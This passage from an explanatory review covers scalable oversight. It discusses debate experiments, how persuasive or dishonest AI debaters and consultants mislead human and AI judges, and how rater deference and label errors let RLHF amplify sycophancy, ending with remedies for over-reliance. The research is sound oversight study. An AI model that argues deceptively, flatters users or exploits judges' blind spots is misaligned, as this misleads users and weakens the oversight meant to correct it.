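Later experiments hid the text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story and could show the judge short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with the original form of consultancy, in which one consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also tested both methods with GPT-4 doing the arguing.

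*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with GPT-4-Turbo. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments and submitted the one that a model standing in for the judge rated most persuasive. The researchers chose 21 human judges from a group of 30, based on the quality of their explanations and their agreement with one another.

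| Study and debaters | Judges correct with debate | Judges correct with consultancy | Judges correct without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | 84% | 74% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Not tested |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | 60% |

Debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4, perhaps because GPT-4 argued so badly for false answers. When a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges still chose the right one 87% of the time, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

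The genuine quotations seem to have been important. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story without the judge being able to tell. When they removed the quotations in a test with an AI judge, the judge's accuracy fell. These experiments therefore support using debate when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks and can prove it is real. They are weaker evidence for using debate on questions that are hard because the reasoning is difficult.

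Judges still had lapses of attention when an opponent was present. Michael and colleagues found that in 38% of the debates between people that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could respond properly. In consultancy, where there is no opposing debater, the most common problem was that the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, accounting for 52% of wrong verdicts. Each method had only about 25 wrong verdicts, so these percentages are rough.

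### What a comparison with consultancy can show

A consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is very different from the models people normally use. A judge who knows about the even split has no reason to trust the recommendation, so a wrong verdict must come from a misleading argument or missing evidence. When a model is usually right and gives its own view, a judge may accept the answer without following the argument, and will often be right to do so. Michael and colleagues chose the even split as a worst case of what might happen in RLHF if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones.

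Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, though the judge in this test was GPT-4-Turbo, not a person. How to interpret this finding depends on the choice of baseline. The consultants were already convincing when they argued for the right answer, so selecting more persuasive arguments mostly helped them when they argued for the wrong one.

| | Less persuasive consultant | More persuasive consultant |
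|---|---|---|
| Judge correct when the consultant is right | 80% | 95% |
| Judge correct when the consultant is wrong | 60% | 30% |
| Judge correct overall, consultant right 50% of the time | 70% | 62.5% |
| Judge correct overall, consultant right 90% of the time | 78% | 88.5% |

With the more persuasive consultant, the judge catches half as many errors as before. Overall accuracy falls if the consultant is right half the time, but rises if the consultant is right 90% of the time. The harm therefore shows up in overall accuracy when right and wrong answers are evenly split, but can be missed when the mix is realistic. But the even split also makes consultancy look worse than the advice people actually get, so consultancy becomes an easy baseline for debate to beat.

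In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made this criticism of their own comparison and added a more realistic one, between open consultancy and open debate. In open debate, one debater argues for the answer the model gives when asked directly, and an opponent argues against it. The arguments came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose own answers were right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task. The judges were AI models, most of them weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

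When Gemini's own answer was wrong, the judges were much more likely to reject it in open debate than in open consultancy, but they did slightly worse in debate when its answer was right. Because Gemini was usually right, overall accuracy was no better with debate and was often lower.

For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused the sessions with assigned sides, selecting those in which the side matched the model's own answer. The judges therefore had no extra reason to trust the consultant, so the experiment shows how persuasive a model can be when it argues for its own wrong answer, rather than how much people defer to a model with a good record. The closest evidence from people is Recchia and colleagues' chat experiment, in which participants who had read an argument for each answer caught more of the model's errors.

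In many of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, debate also improved little on the judges' unaided answers. It helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge, judges weaker than the debaters gained little or nothing from it.

In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that existing debate experiments do not generalise to other oversight methods. They propose measuring the agent score difference, which is how far a method favours a model that tells the truth over one that deceives. Recchia and colleagues also cite 2025 work that criticises consultancy with assigned sides as a benchmark.

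A simple version for the invented example is the gap between how often the consultant convinces the judge when it is right and when it is wrong. This gap falls from 40 points to 25 as the consultant becomes more persuasive, regardless of how often the consultant is right. If the consultant is right half the time, the judge's accuracy is 50% plus half the gap, so it falls too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) instead changes the baseline to a consultant that has no critic but isn't forced to argue for a false answer.

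### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges in the story experiments had no prior opinion, because they had never read the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead had people with differing beliefs about COVID-19 judge factual claims about it, before and after help from AI. Debate raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%. Consultancy with an even split lowered it by 1.3 points. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% with debate, so the human judges could have gained more from it.

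*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people, using the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and consultant. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. For example, American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic airliners, but someone who thinks these airliners never existed will probably also think the policy only supported research into them. About half the participants started with a false general belief of this kind. Each person chose between two statements, read one short debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again.

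Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, but only the rise was statistically significant. The debate group's improvement looks larger because the group started below chance. Random guessing the second time would have raised its accuracy to about 50%, accounting for more than half of the observed gain. The group also had only about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing.

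Other participants provide firmer evidence because they judged a debate alone before discussing it in a group. When Carro and colleagues combined their verdicts with the first group's, 61.3% were correct. Confidence was a useful guide, since 75% of verdicts given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were correct, but only 27.6% of verdicts reached that level. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Majority votes were correct 62.5% of the time, hardly better than the combined individual verdicts.

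The two studies suggest that debate can change the minds of some people who are mistaken, but neither shows that it overcomes strong convictions. Carro and colleagues' participants probably did not hold their beliefs strongly, since the topics were unfamiliar. People who were less sure of their first answer seemed to gain slightly more from debate, though this could be chance. The COVID-19 study is a better test of firm beliefs, and its average gain was smaller.

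AI judges are not an obvious replacement for people. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not statistically significant.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

A debater can also win support in ways that have little to do with the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they had not read. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers told one side to use a biasing technique, such as professional jargon, logical fallacies, greater length or an early framing meant to anchor the judge.

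These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was accusing the culprit. There were too few judges to show that any one technique worked by itself. The 30% of judges who could identify the side that had used a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, so recognising the rhetoric may have helped them resist it.

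Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which the technique changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges and pushed none of them the other way. The rhetoric in ordinary debates may therefore be less effective. However, the debaters had no training against human judges, and a model trained on thousands of human verdicts might find techniques that work better than these four.

In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the gap to speaking order, but differences between the stories could also explain it. The study used only four stories, and the true accusation always came first in two and always second in the other two, so the second pair may have been harder to judge. To isolate the effect of order, researchers would need to present each story in both orders.

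The two rates average 52%, far below the 84% and 88% in the earlier story experiments. These judges were less experienced, and the researchers had paired each culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty. Judges who wrote that they had focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges who explained their choice. This is only a correlation, but it fits with Khan and colleagues' finding that quotations were important.

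### When one side has an advantage

Debaters' persuasive skill can help judges as well as mislead them. Khan and colleagues found that an AI judge became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect across a wider range of tasks. Both studies measured accuracy in debates between two equally skilled copies of a model. Judges may be less accurate if only the dishonest side argues well. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest debater had failed to make good use of important evidence.

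Knowing the model's own answer could also undo much of the benefit of debate. Most of these experiments assigned debaters their sides, so judges had no model's opinion to follow. In practice, judges may see the model's answer before the debate begins. Suppose a judge knows that the model is right 90% of the time, and that the judge would be right 84% of the time from the debate alone. If the model's answer to a yes-or-no question differs from the judge's verdict on the debate, and their errors are independent, the model's accuracy gives odds of 9 to 1 for its answer and the judge's accuracy gives odds of 5.25 to 1 against it. Together, these make the model's answer about 63% likely to be right. A judge who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore side with the model unless the case against it is unusually strong.

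*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) explores how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. Such an argument depends on the pattern of judges' errors as well as their number. If judges make mistakes at random in 20% of debates, the honest side still wins four times out of five, and training still favours honesty. But if judges always misjudge the 20% of questions where a popular belief is false, the dishonest side wins all of those debates. A model could then learn to repeat popular falsehoods while otherwise being honest.

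Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who found in theoretical work that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that juries of varied judges might reduce this risk.

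## How raters' errors pass into the reward model

Systematic errors in the comparisons used to train reward models do more damage than random errors, as they do in debates, and simple algebra shows why.

### From comparisons to rewards

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for turning pairwise comparisons into scores. It gives each answer a reward and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, *m*:

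P(A preferred to B) = σ(*m*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

The logistic function, σ, rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the rewards are equal. If *m* is 1, raters choose A 73% of the time, and if *m* is 0.3, they choose A 57% of the time. Training infers rewards from raters' choices, so if they choose A in 73% of comparisons, the reward model learns to score A 1 point higher than B.

Suppose A is the better answer by a reward difference of *m*, but raters accidentally flip their choice with probability ε. They then choose A with probability 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(σ(*m*) − 1/2). This stays above one half as long as ε is below one half, so random flips shrink the preference but never reverse it. If *m* is 1 and raters flip 20% of their choices, they still choose A 64% of the time, and the learned difference in reward falls from 1 to 0.57.

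Following a wrong recommendation can instead reverse the preference that the reward model learns. If an AI recommends B, and each rater follows it with probability *d* and otherwise judges as before, A wins with probability (1 − *d*)σ(*m*). This drops below one half once *d* exceeds 1 − 1/(2σ(*m*)). That threshold is 32% when *m* is 1 and 13% when *m* is 0.3, so the preference reverses first for close pairs. Beyond the threshold, collecting more comparisons only makes the reward model more likely to score B above A.

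These thresholds apply to a single pair, but a reward model learns patterns across many pairs. Let *p* be the share of correct recommendations among pairs that the reward model treats as alike. The better answer wins with probability (1 − *d*)σ(*m*) + *dp*, which stays above one half whenever *p* is at least one half. The AI's mistakes therefore act much like random flips if they are rare and follow no pattern. A reversal requires a recognisable type of pair on which the AI is usually wrong, such as pairs in which the worse answer cites invented statistics.

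Developers can correct for randomly flipped labels if they know the flip rate, ε. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2ε. The correction fails at ε = 1/2, where the labels contain no information and the divisor is zero.

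The same correction can worsen the error caused by deference. With *m* at 1 and *d* at 40%, the better answer wins only 44% of comparisons. A developer who assumed that 20% of the labels were random flips would adjust this to 40%, even further from the truth.

### Why adding raters does not help

Suppose raters are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority of five is then right 84% of the time. Now suppose that each rater sees a recommendation from a model that is right on 90% of items, and follows it half the time. Each rater's accuracy becomes 85% where the model is right and 35% where it is wrong.

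| Number of raters voting | Raters who ignore the model, all items | Raters who follow it half the time, all items | Raters who follow it half the time, items the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 90% | 24% |
| 25 | 98% | 91% | 6% |

With five raters, the recommendation raises overall accuracy from 84% to 90%, but the majority catches only 24% of the model's errors instead of 84%. With 25 raters, the recommendation lowers overall accuracy too. As with the students who missed rare blasts, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. For raters who are right 70% of the time on their own, this happens when they follow wrong recommendations more than 29% of the time.

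Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suspect that raters under prolonged strain, for instance from reading distressing material, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Suppose 20% of ratings come from raters in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose such an answer. The overall preference then shifts by 3 points, however many ratings the developer collects. A shift from 50% to 53% changes the learned difference in reward by 0.12.

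Raters who share conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and the correlation between ratings within a group is 0.1, they provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. This makes the estimated preference less precise, in addition to the bias caused by the shared shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers as illustrations. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and they have not shown that strain changes preference ratings.

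### Training on labels flipped on purpose

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much damage flipped labels do. Wu flipped up to half of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with about 160,000 training comparisons of chatbot answers. Wu then trained two small reward models on the altered data, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion).

The reward margin is the average difference in score between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected. DeBERTa's margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong, and Gemma's when 33% were. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the margin halves at 25% for close pairs and at a lower percentage for clear ones, so Gemma was less sensitive to wrong labels than the formula suggests.

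Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were flipped, by 2.5 points at 20% and by 4.5 points at 30%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random flips weaken a preference without reversing it. A developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss the damage.

Other experiments also found that reward models tolerate random errors. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that flipping 30% of labels had little effect on performance, though it made the models less confident. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B stayed competitive when a quarter of its labels were random, but learned essentially nothing when all of them were.

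Random labelling errors can strengthen a reward model's bias towards surface features. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. With half the labels flipped, the training data contained no information about which answers people preferred, yet the reward model tended to rank longer answers higher.

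The effect of wrong labels depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu compared each DeBERTa model's choices on test pairs with those of a model trained on the original labels. Flipping the labels on the 30% of training pairs with the clearest preferences changed 23% of these choices. Flipping the 30% with the closest preferences changed 40%, nearly as many as flipping half of all labels at random (44%).

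This result makes deference more worrying, because close pairs are also the first to reverse when raters follow wrong recommendations. Raters may be most willing to follow a recommendation when they can't tell which answer is better. But Wu flipped every pair in the closest 30%, whereas real raters would get many of those pairs right.

Reward models trained on flipped labels were also worse at choosing answers. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 answers, had a reward model pick the best, and scored the pick with the model trained on the original labels. The more labels Wu had flipped, the smaller the gain from picking the best answer, and at 50% the gain disappeared. Every reward model still gave its own picks higher scores as the number of answers grew. The test favoured the original labels because a model trained on them judged the picks. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning.

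Wu could detect flipped labels even when only 10% were flipped, by training several reward models and comparing them with models trained on the original labels. Developers rarely have a clean set of labels to compare against.

### Raters who defend a choice they did not make

Wu also studied people, and the result is more startling but less informative about reward models. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. In four of the 20 comparisons, the page after the participant's choice showed the rejected answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for reasons. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

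One participant chose an answer explaining that Lucifer's title "morning star" comes from the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The study shows that people's stated reasons are unstable, and that asking raters to explain their choices may be a poor way to check those choices. The swap happened after the choice, so it could not have made the choice wrong, and the study does not measure how many labels are wrong. It also doesn't show automation bias, because no machine recommended an answer.

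The 91% may also overstate how many swaps people failed to notice. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, participants wrote reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. Some may have remembered that answer and ignored the swap because it looked like a fault in the page. The reasons clearly drew on the substituted answer in only 21% of trials, and most of the rest were too vague to classify.

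The same study also found that participants' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Where they disagreed, if one answer was better, at least one of the two was wrong, but the figure doesn't show which one or whether the errors are shared.

Using AI judges might not solve the problem. Wu calmly told 15 language models that they had chosen the opposite answer. Nine accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33.0%. When Wu instead argued that the other answer was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time. Most of the models were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may give in less often.

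### How training turns a slight preference into flattery

Once the reward model has learned a slight bias from the ratings, the rest of RLHF can turn it into a large change in the trained model's behaviour.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this for answers that agree with a user's false belief. In the paper's idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

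Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 20% of the time before training, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 55% of the time. The agreeing answer's reward is then higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 7.4, and the model then agrees 65% of the time. If raters preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time, only ten percentage points less, training would instead reduce agreement from 20% to about 3%.

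Training does not always favour the kind of answer that wins most comparisons, because the formula also depends on the strength of preferences. Suppose agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time in nine-tenths of pairs but only 1% of the time in the rest, perhaps because agreement there would be dangerous. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, yet their average reward is slightly lower than that of corrections. Weak optimisation would then reduce agreement. Training changes little if the model already gives the same kind of answer almost every time.

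Shapira and colleagues then tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons. They used many prompts in which a user stated a mistaken belief or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from more and more candidates, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

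The reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts. Some of the preference for agreement may be a preference for style, because the researchers told the model to be supportive in one condition and accurate in the other, and did not control for length or tone. The reward models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

Raters can favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as on Chatbot Arena, but they have not tested this. They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief, which requires a reliable way to detect such answers.

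The same mathematics applies to any trait that is more common in the answers an AI assistant recommends to raters. For example, if raters often follow an assistant that tends to recommend confident answers, the reward model can learn to reward confidence, and training can then amplify that confidence.

### When the labels train the next model

Amplification can also happen over several generations, if a model influences the labels that train its successor. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) describes a simple version in which developers repeatedly retrain a model, each time adding some examples labelled by people and others labelled by the current model. If a rater accepts every suggestion, the model has effectively labelled that rater's examples, but the developer still counts them as labelled by a person.

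Mitchell and colleagues worry about a similar loop in agents trained on people's approvals. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) raises the same concern about medical software that learns from whether doctors accept its advice, but reports no measurement of the effect.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated such a loop with 31,269 intensive-care records. Their model predicted which patients would die. A false prediction of death might lead doctors to offer palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient might then die. The researchers represented this by relabeling such patients as "died" and retraining the model on the changed labels.

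The model's false alarms kept increasing when the simulated doctors always trusted it. In one test, its AUC, a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk, stayed level, so the usual measure of quality did not reveal the problem, as in Wu's experiment. The false alarms increased more slowly when the doctors trusted the model only some of the time, or when retraining included the original, uncorrupted data.

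The medical loop is harder to detect than one in preference data because the wrong prediction comes true. A rater who accepts a wrong label changes only the record, so someone who checks the item independently can still find the error.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 participants look at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judge whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers gave that answer 65% of the time.

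New participants then judged other groups of faces. They answered each one first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the interaction, this rose to 56% of their first answers, and to 61% in the last block. Asking people to answer first therefore does not make them fully independent of a model they have worked with for some time.

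Bias did not grow in this way when other people replaced the network. It grew less when participants believed the network was a person, so some of the effect came from knowing that the advice was from an AI. The researchers did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, which would have completed the loop.

Glickman and Sharot also showed that random errors can amplify a shared bias. When they trained the network on accurate labels with a 3% bias towards "more sad", it reproduced the 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time, because the labels contained no other pattern to learn and its best guess was always the more common answer. Random errors are therefore more harmful than the Bradley-Terry calculation suggests, because they can hide the evidence that would otherwise outweigh a shared bias.

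In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) present a mathematical model of a loop of this kind, in which an AI learns from many people's opinions and the people learn from the AI. Each person treats the AI's view as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own, and so counts the same evidence twice. If *n* people each give the AI's view a weight of λ₂ relative to their own, and the AI gives each person's view a weight of λ₁, the group settles on a false belief whenever *n*λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. With 100 people, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

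The result assumes that people keep treating the AI as independent and don't trust it less as the group grows. Fact-checking and other outside evidence would counteract the effect. Qiu and colleagues also studied real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the variety of ideas in users' messages sometimes dropped after a new version came out. In some cases variety increased over time, and a drop doesn't mean that users' beliefs became false.

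*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such loops make biases stronger with each generation of models. The best direct test is more reassuring. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or contempt for humanity, then trained each new model on text from the one before. The trait usually stayed the same or faded. In one set of 270 runs with synthetic documents, it grew in only 12.

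The main exception was DPO. When Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its latest answers to those of the original model, its traits often grew extreme. This mostly stopped when they restarted from the original model in each round. The experiment had no human raters and assumed that people would always prefer the newer answers. Raters who defer to a model's opinion of its own answers could produce this kind of data, so the danger seems greatest when developers keep updating one model on fresh ratings.

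### Evidence from real preference data

Real preference data contain errors, especially where the choice is difficult. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that wrong labels are widespread in public datasets and notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), the 20% of comparisons with the weakest preferences made a reward model worse, and reversing the labels that the researchers' method identified as wrong improved it. These results can't show whether raters made the errors independently or tended to make the same ones.

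The evidence is better for a shared bias towards agreement. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that in existing preference data, people favoured answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

Shared errors can also come from the software that processes the ratings. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Nobody noticed the bug until someone inspected the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

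Separate studies support two steps by which deference to an AI could damage a reward model. Schroeder and colleagues showed that an AI's suggestions move people's labels towards its own, and Wu showed that wrong labels on close pairs can ruin a reward model. Neither trained a reward model on preferences from raters who had seen an AI's recommendation, so the 13% and 32% thresholds are predictions from the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers could test them by having people rate the same pairs with and without recommendations, training a reward model on each set of ratings, and comparing the two models on pairs where the recommendation was wrong.

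## Ways to reduce over-reliance

Adding raters cannot remove errors that many raters make by following the same recommendation, so developers have to change how each rater works. Some remedies change what the assistant shows. For example, showing fact-checkers quotations without a verdict helped them, and showing people arguments for both sides made them less likely to accept a wrong answer. Others keep the recommendation but change when raters see it, what they know about its faults, or whether anyone checks their work. Most of these remedies take time or lead people to reject more good advice.

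### Answering before seeing the advice

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forms of cognitive forcing in an experiment with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI offered suggestions with short explanations. On a quarter of the questions, it named the wrong ingredient as the main source of carbohydrate. In the forcing conditions, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

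| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right ingredient on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | Not applicable | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 64% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 57% |

The forcing designs more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people without the AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the designs must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The figures imply a fall from about 72% to 67%. People also found the forcing designs more complex to use. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the benefit was not specific to answering first.

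In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested answering first as the only measure and got less encouraging results. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students judged whether 40 recorded heart sounds were normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording. The others gave their own verdict first, then saw the AI's and could change their minds. Everyone had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its verdicts so that it got worse over time. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

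Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. In the last block, the answer-first group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. This gap is only about 1.75 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, although the groups' accuracy did change differently over the blocks. Averaged over all four blocks, the groups did about equally well. The trial therefore provides no evidence that answering first helped, and only weak evidence that it did harm.

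Participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's verdicts, stayed about equally accurate throughout the session. They could therefore still judge the recordings when the AI failed, but they gave up right answers after seeing its verdicts. Their confidence in their first answers still fell over the session, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people came to doubt their own judgment rather than the AI. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it when asked directly about changes.

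Deference explains this better than anchoring. Suppose a doctor who is right 80% of the time believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree, the doctor should think the AI is six times as likely as the doctor to be right. Answering first protects the doctor's initial judgment from the AI's influence, but it doesn't correct a false belief about the AI's accuracy. The AI's mistakes were also easier to recognise in the meal experiment, because it had overlooked a food visible in the picture.

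### Holding people accountable

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students in a simulated combat task. Students with a decision aid that was right 60% of the time misidentified more targets than students with one that was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

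Accountability has been less effective with professionals. Mosier and colleagues found that imposing it on airline pilots did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation, but the researchers looked for this link only after seeing the results, and it may be that careful people feel more accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring study in which showing people ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score helped, but reminding them that the final decision was theirs did not.

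Pilots may have had little to gain from added accountability because they already feel responsible for their aircraft. Crowd workers may feel less responsible, but reminding them of their responsibility is unlikely to change much unless someone can later tell whether their judgments were right. Bonuses for accuracy have mostly failed to make raters catch more errors. Accountability could even increase deference, since raters who expect blame for mistakes may find it safer to agree with a model that is usually right.

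### Training and warnings

In Skitka's flying task, explaining automation errors to students reduced commission errors but not omission errors, even though the students were told to watch the gauges when the aid was silent. In a review of over-reliance on alerting systems, Alberdi (2009) argues that training and changes in procedure are popular responses but do not address all its causes.

Letting people experience the aid's failures may not be enough, since three early errors made no difference to crowd workers in a study by Beck and colleagues. But programmers in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after seeing how their first solutions had performed, so raters may need to find out which errors they missed.

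European law relies on a weaker measure, which is making people aware of the bias. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware" that they may tend to rely on the output automatically or too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias.

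Laux and Ruschemeier criticise how the EU AI Act divides responsibility. The company that provides a system must enable the people overseeing it to be aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system, where workload and procedures also matter. That organisation must assign competent people to oversight, but it has no duty to enable their awareness of the bias. The provider's duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Article 14, which covers human oversight, would not normally apply to people who rate chatbot answers for training, but a developer could easily adopt the same approach by adding a warning to the rating page.

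Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, tested a warning to be sceptical of a language model's suggestions because of anchoring. Six analysts labelled the topics in school improvement plans. They labelled some plans alone, some with the model's suggestions, and some with both the suggestions and the warning. They agreed with the model 55% of the time when working alone, 73% with suggestions and 71% with the warning added.

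The warning therefore removed very little of the model's influence. Some of that influence may have been useful, but the study had no independent answer key to show which suggestions were wrong. The analysts worked fastest with the warning, at 90 words a minute compared with 71 with suggestions alone, possibly because they always did those plans last and had had more practice.

An earlier stage of the study gives a similar impression. Pairs of analysts listed topics, and two of the pairs received a list of eight from the model. The pair who had read the warning had seven topics that overlapped with the model's, compared with three for the pair with no warning. With only two people in each condition, this is little more than an anecdote, but it gives no reason to think awareness made people more independent.

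### Planting known errors

A developer can measure over-reliance by planting wrong outputs among the ordinary ones and counting how many each rater catches. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this to executives who present human review as a safeguard. To measure automation bias, the developer should pair each wrong output with the kind of recommendation the rater normally sees, such as a confident verdict that a false answer is correct. The developer must also remove the planted items before using the ratings as training data.

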